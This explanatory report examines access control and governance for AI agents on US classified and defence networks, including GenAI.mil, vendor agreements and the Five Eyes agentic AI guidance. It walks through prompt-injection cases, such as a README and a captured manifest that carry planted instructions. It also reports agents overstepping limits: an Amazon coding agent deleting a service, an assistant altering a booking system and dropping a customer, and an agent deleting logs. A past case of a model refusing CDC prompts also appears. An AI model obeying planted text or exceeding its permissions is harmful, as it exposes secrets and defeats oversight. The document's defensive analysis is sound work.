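# AI agents on classified and defence networks: access control, governance and the security conditions for deployment

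## Classified networks, AI agents and the four questions about access

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools, memory and credentials so that it can carry out several steps towards a goal, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies now run such agents, or plan to, on networks that hold sensitive and classified information. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, especially the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). Officials there work under long-standing rules about who may see what. Those rules were written for people, who hold a clearance, sign an agreement, complete training and face sanctions if they leak. An agent opens the same files without meeting any of these conditions.

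### Who may see what

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed and the Information Security Oversight Office oversees, sets three levels of classification for US information. Officials mark information confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be exceptionally grave. A person may see the information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information.

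"Clearance" usually means the finding of eligibility, which rests on a background investigation. A separate executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, makes that investigation a condition of eligibility for every employee. Need-to-know is narrower. Someone with a top-secret clearance may read only the top-secret documents that their job requires, and somebody has to judge which those are.

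Compartments further divide the material by subject. A compartment is open only to people approved for that subject, whatever their clearance, so two analysts with the same clearance may be unable to discuss their work with each other. The 2009 order provides for one type of compartment, the special access programme. Only a few senior officials may create one, and they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary eligibility rules do not protect it well enough.

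The order also covers derivative classification, which includes extracting or summarising classified material in a new document. Anyone who does this must carry over the sources' markings, be identified by name or personal identifier as the person who made that decision, and take training at least every two years or lose the authority to mark. Under a related provision, a compilation of unclassified facts may be classified if it reveals a connection that none of the facts reveals alone.

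### The networks and their grades

The Pentagon keeps information of different classification levels on different networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, SIPRNet secret and JWICS top secret. Much of the information on NIPRNet is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not public because rules restrict its access and release.

Some networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Where data has to pass between classification levels, it goes through a cross-domain solution, a device or service that inspects the data and lets through what policy allows. Isolation makes AI models harder to update. A developer can update a commercial model in its own data centre at any time, but on an isolated network somebody has to bring in and install the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for each new version.

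Cloud systems have their own scale, the Impact Level, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

| Impact Level | What the system may hold | How it connects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that is not CUI | Through the cloud provider's own internet connection |
| 4 | CUI | Through a Pentagon access point, with Pentagon monitoring |
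| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | As for level 4, but only in government clouds that stand alone or join secret networks |

The guide has no level 7 and leaves missions above secret to other policies, but officials still use the label. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, released on 1 May 2026, says commercial AI is to be deployed at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes level 7 only as systems for "highly restricted data". An outsider can look up many of the controls that apply to an agent at level 6, but this guide does not provide them for level 7.

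The Pentagon gives a cloud service a provisional authorisation, which confirms that the service meets the requirements of its level. Before running a system on that service, a programme manager must also obtain an authorisation to operate, in which a designated official accepts the remaining risk. That risk is harder to describe for an agent than for ordinary software. Programmers fix the order of ordinary software's actions in advance, so the official knows roughly what it will do, whereas an agent's actions depend on its task and the text it reads while working. Other requirements are also hard to apply to agents. For example, DISA requires administrators of systems at levels 4 to 6 to be US citizens, US nationals or other "U.S. persons", and there is no obvious way to apply that test to a program with administrator rights.

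### What an agent adds to a chatbot

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of a model and ordinary software. The model plans, and a memory stores earlier steps and background knowledge, sometimes across sessions. Tools connect the model to its surroundings. Retrieval tools search or read, while execution tools change something by writing a file, running a command or sending an email. A chatbot, by contrast, only produces text, so a person still has to act on a bad answer.

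The parts work in a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing the action and updating the record of what has happened (Dehghantanha, 2026). The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

Tools on a real network require a login, so an agent needs credentials. These give it delegated authority, meaning that it acts on someone's behalf with some or all of that person's rights. The agent might use the analyst's own login or an account that many users share. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries, instead recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The choice determines who the other systems on the network identify as the source of a request.

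### One task, step by step

Suppose an analyst on a secret network asks an agent to summarise this month's reports on a foreign port, check them against a database of ship movements, and draft a message to a liaison officer in an allied navy.

The analyst signs in with a smart card and types the request, and the model turns it into a plan. The access rules are satisfied so far, because an identified and cleared person is at the keyboard. After that, however, the network receives requests that the analyst did not make individually.

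Next the agent searches the reports, and the search tool returns forty. People with a secret clearance may hold any report on this network, but this analyst may not need to know what is in all forty. An analyst working by hand would open a few, skip others, and perhaps ask a colleague before opening one from an unfamiliar programme. Software is selective in this way only if someone has designed it to be. Dehghantanha points out that a search tool that does not apply each document's permissions can return documents the user is not entitled to see.

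The agent then queries the ship database, which checks a login. If the agent uses the analyst's login, it can reach everything the analyst can, including compartments unrelated to the port. If it uses a shared account, it may be able to reach more than any one analyst could. The people who approved access to a compartment approved only named individuals, so the agent itself has no approval.

The reports and the ship movements are now together in the text the model is working on, so the rule on compilations applies. A ship's arrival date and a line about a warehouse may each be harmless alone but revealing when combined, which an experienced officer might notice. If the agent also saves a summary to its memory, a fact from one compartment can appear in next week's answer to somebody outside it.

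Drafting the message is derivative classification. The order wants a named and trained person to carry the markings forward, and the agent is neither. The analyst can put a name to the draft, but would then be vouching for a summary of forty reports without having read most of them. (Researchers have begun to write formal rules by which software could work out the label itself.)

The last step is sending the message. Disclosure to a foreign government needs a legal basis or the consent of the agency that originated the information, and the message may have to pass through a cross-domain solution to reach the allied network. The cross-domain solution can check formats and markings, but it will have much more trouble detecting that a correctly marked paragraph reveals a source.

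### Instructions hidden in the reading

So far the agent has done only what the analyst wanted, but prompt injection can change that. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents together as text and has no dependable way to tell which instructions to follow. The attacker does not need access to the agent. Kim and colleagues call the attack "indirect" prompt injection when the text is planted in a web page or document. They consider an attacker who can do only this the most constrained in their survey, but still highly realistic.

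In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. The project's description file contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a program from the attacker's site. The assistant reads the file as part of its work, adds the instruction to its plan, and uses its command tool to carry it out. The attack works only because the system trusts retrieved text and nothing checks the command before it runs.

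This can happen on a classified network even though outsiders cannot post documents there, because intelligence agencies collect what adversaries write, including intercepted mail, seized laptops and foreign web pages, and bring it inside to read. An adversary who suspects that an agent will read the material can plant instructions in it. In the port example, a captured shipping manifest might contain a hidden instruction to look up informants at the port and add their names to the draft.

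If the agent holds the analyst's login, the database will return the names, because the login is genuine and the analyst may well have the right to see them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar commercial case, in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's identity. An air gap would make it harder to get stolen names out of the building, but it would not stop the agent from showing them to a colleague outside the compartment or from altering an assessment.

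Filters that look for hidden instructions help, but Dehghantanha judges current ones not yet reliable and advises operators to assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. If that is right, much of the protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do. The principle of least privilege is to give a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Need-to-know is much the same idea applied to people. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job ends and a fresh permission check at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval that the system granted at start-up and never rechecked. Friar and Payne (2025) pass on similar advice in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a brief literature search for the Pentagon, and add an audit of each session that traces actions back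 to an identity.

For the port task, least privilege might mean the agent can read reports on that port, query one table of ship movements without changing it, and save a draft but not send it. The planted line about informants would then achieve little, because the agent cannot access their names, though a planted line that only distorts the summary would still work.

A fair objection to this is that it makes agents less useful. An agent is valuable because it can work out for itself how to reach a loosely stated goal, and nobody can list in advance everything it will need. Kim and colleagues find a general trade-off between flexibility and security. A simple chatbot offers one path of attack, from the user's input to the model's output, and each new tool, data source or memory opens more. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that organisations often grant permissions too broadly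 at the design stage, and gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

### Four questions for every case

In June 2026 Dave Wajsgras, chairman and chief executive of Everfox, proposed three questions about AI on classified networks in a contributed article for The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site. He also cited reported unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, as a warning, though he acknowledged that the report might not be true. Everfox sells cross-domain products, and the article presents them as the foundation that AI on these networks requires, so that claim deserves less weight. The questions are useful without it, because each concerns a point where the port task ran into a rule. Official guidance adds a fourth question.

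1. What enters the model? Wajsgras has in mind training data and the commercial models themselves, which may bring stale or deliberately poisoned content into a classified environment. The documents that an agent retrieves while it works belong here as well, and with them prompt injection.

2. Who and what can reach it? His list runs from cleared analysts to coalition partners, operators in the field and the teams that install the system. All of them need access, and the danger he sees is that a shared AI service "collapses" networks that officials meant to keep apart. The "what" matters as much as the "who", since other programs and other agents may also be able to give the agent work.

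3. Where does the agent reach out? Every call to a database, a mission system or a partner's network has to respect the classification of what it touches. Credentials, compartments and least privilege decide the answer.

4. Who can see, stop and undo what the agent does? An agent can do harm without crossing any boundary, by deleting a record that it had every right to edit. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends live monitoring, a means of interrupting a task, human approval before high-impact steps, and a way to reverse actions afterwards. It concedes that agents can work faster than people can watch, and that their logs are long and repetitive.

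The last of these can fail even in everyday settings. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant in Australia, asked to book gym classes, altered the booking system to reserve places beyond the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. Gym staff can presumably put the customer back on the list, but nobody can take back the analyst's message once the liaison officer has read it. On a classified network, it must therefore be possible to stop an agent before it sends anything.

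## The Pentagon's deployment, from GenAI.mil to secret and top-secret networks

The Pentagon's largest known AI deployment is on an unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. It opened to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors on 9 December 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini as its only product. It runs at Impact Level 5, so users may enter controlled unclassified information (CUI) but nothing classified. In February 2026, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported a million users after two months. By July there were almost 1.7 million, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Some classified systems had a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, before GenAI.mil existed. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to bring in technology from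 eight other companies.

### Agent Designer and the 103,000 agents

GenAI.mil began as a chatbot platform. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets people build agents without writing code. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of 10 March, presents it as a tool for repetitive, multi-step administrative tasks. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the tool helps clarify what they want and then builds the agent. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives examples such as writing after-action reports, turning CUI images into memos and analysing financial data.

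The figure of 103,000 agents comes from an unnamed Pentagon official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The official said staff had built that many by mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, and had used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, each being one use of one agent by one person. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, put the number at about 100,000 on the record on 23 April. He gave a timeframe of two weeks, although the launch was six weeks earlier. On 1 May the War Department claimed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Either the number had at least doubled in about a fortnight or the Pentagon was counting differently.

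The total is a poor guide to how much access these agents have. The average is about eleven sessions per agent, and the official said that a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week, so most of the others have probably run only a few times. Many may also be little more than chatbots. Kelly's examples include drafting award submissions and breaking a large goal into a checklist, and a chatbot with saved instructions could do either without any credentials. The total does show that agents are easy to make, which matters for anyone who has to supervise them.

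### Who may build an agent and who checks it

Anyone with access to GenAI.mil may build an agent, and the launch announcement says that builders can share their agents with teams "for immediate deployment". It does not mention anyone approving an agent before colleagues use it.

The announcement also says that agents can take in "various data sources", without specifying whether a shared agent works with the permissions of the person who built it or the person using it. Suppose a comptroller builds an agent on a folder of contract files and shares it with forty colleagues. If the agent keeps the comptroller's permissions, all forty can use it to get information from files that some of them are not allowed to open. That is a problem even for CUI, and on a secret network it would bypass need-to-know restrictions.

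Officials describe human review more clearly than any other safeguard. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said that the agents produce drafts, which a person should check before submitting. A reviewer who knows the material can catch errors in a draft, but review does much less to prevent an agent from retrieving files it should not access, because the retrieval happens before anyone sees the draft.

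The agents also have an authorisation to operate at Impact Level 5, which the official cited as evidence of "rigorous security controls". It is hard to see how anyone could have assessed 103,000 agents one by one in five weeks, so the authorisation presumably covers the platform and whatever people build on it. If so, whoever signed it accepted the risk of agents that did not yet exist. That could be reasonable if the platform tightly limits what any agent can do. The official mentioned "clear operational boundaries" but did not describe them.

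Glassman said staff are under pressure to use the platform, and he linked this to the colleagues the department had lost through a resignation programme and the extra work from the conflict in Iran. A short-staffed office has the least time to review drafts carefully. He described a team that had too few people to write a report for Congress and used GenAI.mil. The team said the report was its best in five years. DefenseScoop does not report how the team checked it.

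Other officials argue that delay is the greater danger. Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, told an intelligence conference that the United States is in a race and cannot take five to ten years to bring in something new. Robert Malpass, a colleague responsible for intelligence, praised the department's test and evaluation team and added, "I'm on team 'Go Fast.'" Breaking Defense presented these remarks alongside the case of Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that reportedly deleted a service without asking anyone, in order to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage. Speed is a good reason to adopt AI, but a weaker reason to let people share an agent that nobody has reviewed. A quick automatic check of an agent's data sources and permissions would take little time.

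### ChatGPT and Grok

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both cleared Impact Level 5. ChatGPT Mil includes custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up with their own instructions and files. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Air Force's Personnel Center, lists "reusable playbooks" among Grok's features. Agent Designer is therefore no longer the only way for staff to build a reusable assistant.

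Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the fullest account of the testing. Work on a version that could handle CUI began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, but deployment took until the end of August. A former defence official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". The Pentagon has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

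The resulting system is separate from the commercial ChatGPT, and Fortune (2026) adds that it keeps data within its own environment. This protects CUI from leaking to the public product, but it does not determine which CUI each user's assistant may read. The Pentagon has described the product publicly without releasing the test results, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly testers examined this internal access.

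Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI's reasons are partly practical, since ChatGPT needs a connection and a lot of computing power. The Pentagon is testing other tools for combat.

### The agreements of 1 May 2026

The Pentagon had announced plans for more sensitive networks before ChatGPT Mil arrived. On 1 May 2026 it named seven companies that would deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, distinguished open-source suppliers and proprietary model companies from infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

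The agreements allow "lawful operational use". The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 had already required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic, which insisted on two restrictions, is not on the list. Under such a clause, the supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first to judge what is lawful. The phrase concerns the purpose of the work and has little to do with access, so an agent may be working for a lawful purpose even when it opens a compartment its user is not approved for.

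When the Pentagon made the announcement, some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The announcement did not include a date for the models' arrival or what the companies would be paid, and Federal News Network found it unclear how the department would use the models. The announcement also did not cover controls, such as which tools an agent may have on a secret network and who will read its logs, although the Five Eyes agencies published guidance on such matters the same day.

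Mapes told Federal News Network that he wants GenAI.mil itself to move up to Impact Levels 6 and 7, with more models, for "anybody with a [Common Access Card]". This standard Pentagon smart card identifies its holder but doesn't establish what they may read. Mapes presumably meant people who already have access to the relevant network. Even so, a single portal for everyone on a secret network is the kind of shared service that Wajsgras worried about, because its users would have the same clearance but different needs to know. The portal would have to apply each person's permissions to every search, and nobody has explained publicly how it will.

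Michael defended the number of suppliers by saying that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". If one company withdraws or the government bans it, the others can continue supplying models. But each additional model needs its own inspection, authorisation and updates, all of which are slow on an isolated network.

### How a commercial model reaches an isolated network

Much of the procedure can be pieced together from the lawsuit over Anthropic's exclusion and from ordinary practice on isolated networks, though no single public document sets out all of it. The main source is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic made for national security users.

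An AI company first needs its own clearance. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. The vetting covers the company, so the model still has to be checked separately.

Next the developer prepares a version for government use. The usage policy for Pentagon work permitted several activities that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A commercial model can cause problems even in civilian work. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

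Someone then has to move the weights and the software that runs them across the gap, usually by copying them to approved storage media. Where a controlled connection exists, they can go through a cross-domain solution instead. The machines on the other side may belong to another company. The Pentagon, for example, has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

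When the files arrive, staff can compute a short code from the weights and compare it with the developer's, since changing even one number would change the code. They can also scan the accompanying software for malware. Neither check shows how the model will behave. The weights are billions of numbers, and no inspector can find a hidden tendency to leak names or ignore an order by reading them. The government conceded in the lawsuit that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

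Inspectors therefore have to rely on testing. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon can test its models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Testers can ask a model thousands of questions and plant instructions in the text it processes. But they can easily miss a fault that only an unusual input triggers, and an adversary would look for such inputs.

If the tests go well, an official authorises the system. Administrators then connect the model to databases, search tools and accounts, which makes it an agent. This step probably matters more for access control than all the earlier ones, and an official who authorised only the model would miss most of the risk, because the same model can do far more with an administrator's login than with read-only access to one table.

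Each new version has to come in by the same route. This protects the network from a developer's careless update, but a weakness the developer has fixed on its commercial service may remain on the classified one for weeks or months. The Pentagon can shorten the delay by testing less, which makes a careless update more likely to get through, or it can limit each agent's permissions so tightly that an outdated model can do little damage.

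Once the model is running, the developer can no longer see how it is used. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot change what the model does. Anthropic's usage policy is part of the contract, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch".

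Keeping the supplier out of the classified network helps security in one respect, because the supplier cannot switch off a model in the middle of an operation and a spy on its staff has no connection through which to read secrets. But it also leaves the Pentagon solely responsible for noticing that somebody is abusing the model or that it has started to misbehave, which the developer's own safety team may notice on the commercial service. The risk scores are useful only if someone at the Pentagon reads them and has the authority to stop the agent, and the court does not say who that would be in its account of Claude Gov.

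### What OpenAI and Google have agreed to

OpenAI says it has kept more control than this. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, describes a cloud-only deployment for classified environments. OpenAI operates the "safety stack" around the model and can update its classifiers, which are programs that screen for forbidden uses. It does not supply models without safety training, and it does not install models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as drones.

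The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and from making other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval. A clause added on 2 March rules out the intentional surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI published these terms two months before the 1 May announcement and has not said in that publication whether the later agreement keeps them.

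The arrangement also includes cleared OpenAI engineers who work alongside the government and cleared safety researchers who are "in the loop". This could provide some of the visibility that Anthropic lacks, since a person inside the classified environment can examine a misbehaving agent and help repair it. For the most sensitive work, however, OpenAI's staff would also need approval for each compartment to see what the agent does there. If they get wide approval, they become a new group of insiders who can read across many programmes. The classifiers raise a similar problem, because screening every prompt exposes them to every secret in those prompts. OpenAI is confident that the arrangement lets it verify its limits independently, but it does not explain how its staff would see enough to do so.

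Google's terms are reportedly looser than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Google agreed to change its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal because Google cannot veto any use. 9to5Google quotes the reported contract as denying Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

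The Pentagon has a reasonable case here. A filter that blocks discussion of explosives hinders a bomb-disposal unit, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces use a tool. But "safety settings and filters" could cover both filters that block topics and filters that catch planted instructions, and a commander who wants the first kind removed may want to keep the second. Both companies' published terms deal mostly with what the Pentagon may do with AI, and much less with what an agent may open.

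### Training on classified data

Up to now, models on classified networks have not been trained on classified data. When an agent retrieves a report, the model can use the text for that task, but its weights don't change. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and company staff would need a clearance to see it. The Pentagon would try the method on unclassified data first.

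Training AI models on classified data makes need-to-know much harder to enforce. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original report's warning that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) reports that security experts fear leaks inside the government that existing safeguards may not prevent.

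In the port task from earlier, suppose the agent's model learned in training, from a compartment on human sources, that a harbour official is an informant. An analyst outside that compartment asks the agent who might know about a delayed ship, and it suggests the official. The agent did not open a file, so there was no permission to check and nothing unusual appears in the log. The analyst may not even realise that the name is secret.

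The Pentagon could reduce this danger by training a separate model for each compartment, or by restricting a model to people approved to see everything in its training data. The first approach means more models to install and maintain. The second leaves very few users for a broadly trained model, although its breadth is presumably what makes it attractive. Mistakes would also be hard to undo. If an agency later moves a report to a tighter compartment, the only dependable way to remove its contents from the model is to retrain it without them.

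Keeping training data unclassified would solve only part of the problem, because an agent can also produce a secret by combining what it reads. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical example that Garrett Lee of Broadcom gave as a warning at a conference in November 2026. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. Somebody asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and it answers with a list of military weaknesses that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security software, but the warning applies the old rule on compilations to a system that produces them constantly. If the system retrieves documents, it can record which ones it used, and the answer could be labelled on that basis, but no such record exists for what a model learned in training.

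### Cyber work, targets and network defence

People already use agents for much more than award submissions. MeriTalk also reports that Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, built an agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures are the developer's own and don't measure how often the agents are wrong.

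*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes an agent tool for choosing targets and continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. Claude had already helped to analyse targets in Iran, according to MIT Technology Review. Speed puts particular strain on human approval here, because a commander can approve a target in a few seconds but needs longer to find out which report it came from and whether that report is still current. If the tool does not show its sources alongside each option, the commander's approval will provide little check on the target.

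On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300, with tasks that include identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials whom the GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages real-time monitoring. If a project's own officials do not know this, there may be nobody to stop it when it goes wrong. The division that helps staff apply the memo had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Ten projects are a small sample, some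 were at an early stage, and some may not be agents.

Army Cyber Command has described a more gradual method. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen service members and civilians under a colonel, to build agents for the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, explained the method in October (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The team started with a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents first work in a sandbox, a closed copy or test area where mistakes do no harm. People check the agents' work, retrain them and, over time, let them onto the Army's network.

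Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". He credited a tight framework that treats each agent like a novice human operator, with strict limits on what it may do. His command plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". This is far more careful than letting three million people build agents and share them at once. But a good record is weaker evidence about an agent than about a soldier, who after a year of good work has usually earned some trust, even in situations nobody rehearsed. The agent's record covers only the inputs it has received so far, and an attacker can write new ones. Agents that defend a network are especially exposed because they have to read log entries, file names and code that intruders may have written. A year of good behaviour is a fair reason to give such an agent more work of the same kind, but not to stop checking its permissions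 at each request.

The Army is nevertheless expanding the effort. Task Force Lexington shares its tools with other military cyber organisations, and a separate programme, Project Griffin, is meant to produce a set of agents for network defence. More than 100 companies submitted proposals. The Army had narrowed them to two by October and planned to announce both awards that week.

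## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the fullest official advice on AI agents, came out on 1 May 2026, just as the Pentagon announced its agreements for secret and top-secret networks. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published it with five other government cyber agencies. All six belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The NSA was therefore recommending caution about agents while another part of the Pentagon was preparing to put commercial AI on its most sensitive networks.

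The May 2026 guidance was the Five Eyes agencies' first on AI agents. They had already issued joint guides on developing AI systems in 2023 and deploying them in 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. The new guidance contains more than 100 legally non-binding recommendations in 30 pages, by the count in Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

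### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They illustrate each group with an invented example from ordinary business, and most of the examples apply to a classified network with little change.

Privilege risks come from agents that can do more than their task requires. In the guidance's example, an attacker exploits a company's purchasing agent through a minor tool. The company had given the agent wide access to reduce friction and had reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents had come to rely on its output without checking it, so the attacker gains their trust as well as the agent's access. If the agent could prepare payments but not approve them, the attacker could do little more than draft payments. On a secret network, an agent that keeps stopping to request access to reports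 might create the same temptation to give it access to everything.

Design and configuration risks arise from how people assemble the system. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds another firm's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the old approval. Because little separates this agent from the others, the attacker then moves to those that handle billing and refunds. Outdated approvals can also breach need-to-know without an attacker. If an analyst leaves a project on Monday, an agent that checked their permissions the previous Friday may keep opening the project's files.

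Behaviour risks include agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart. In the agencies' longer example, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence. This is an odd choice for the behaviour group, since the agent does what the insider asks. The fault lies in permissions that let it delete the logs at the request of someone outside the privileged IT group.

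When several agents work together, a failure can spread without any one serious bug. The agencies' example of structural risk starts with a small flaw that makes agents repeatedly revise their plans and pass vague subtasks to each other. The extra traffic strains the system and some parts fail. One agent fills the gap with invented output, which the next agent accepts as true. Another picks a malicious tool, whose replies contain instructions that compromise a further agent. In intelligence work, the invented output alone could do damage, because if three agents repeat a detail that a fourth made up, an analyst may mistake the repetition for corroboration.

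Accountability risks appear when someone tries to find out what happened. If several agents handle a payment together and get it wrong, each has made only a small part of the decision, and the logs are fragmented. Running the task again may not show what happened, because an agent can act differently on an identical prompt. For classified material this is also a legal problem, since the rules on derivative classification require a named person to be responsible for each marking decision.

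### The conditions the agencies set

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and they want operators to keep a registry of approved agents and their roles. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running and refuse access to any agent not listed. An agent should prove its identity again before every privileged request, and be able to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Pentagon officials have given a count of the agents on GenAI.mil, so they must keep some record of them, but a registry of this kind would also need to show what each agent may do.

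The agencies say that privileges should be as narrow as possible and end with the task, and that high-impact actions should need credentials issued only at that moment. An agent must not change its own privileges. If it delegates work, the permission it passes on should expire, and the system should record who granted what to whom. The agencies also suggest dividing duties between agents, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the port task, for example, one agent could read captured documents but not send anything, while another could send messages but not open the documents. An instruction planted in a document would then reach only the agent that cannot act on it, unless that agent copied it into its summary for the other. The agencies therefore recommend strict controls on these handoffs too.

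People should approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. System designers or operators should decide which actions need this approval, because an agent that could decide this could also exempt its own actions. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is a weaker safeguard if they run on the same model, because text that fools one may well fool the rest.

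The agencies say monitoring should cover what happens inside the agent as well as its inputs and outputs. They want a record of each tool the agent used and what it retrieved, and separate systems that check the agent's reports against the system logs. The agent should not be able to write to those logs, and any request to delete them should require a person's approval. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt, which on its own falls well short of this, although the Pentagon may keep other logs.

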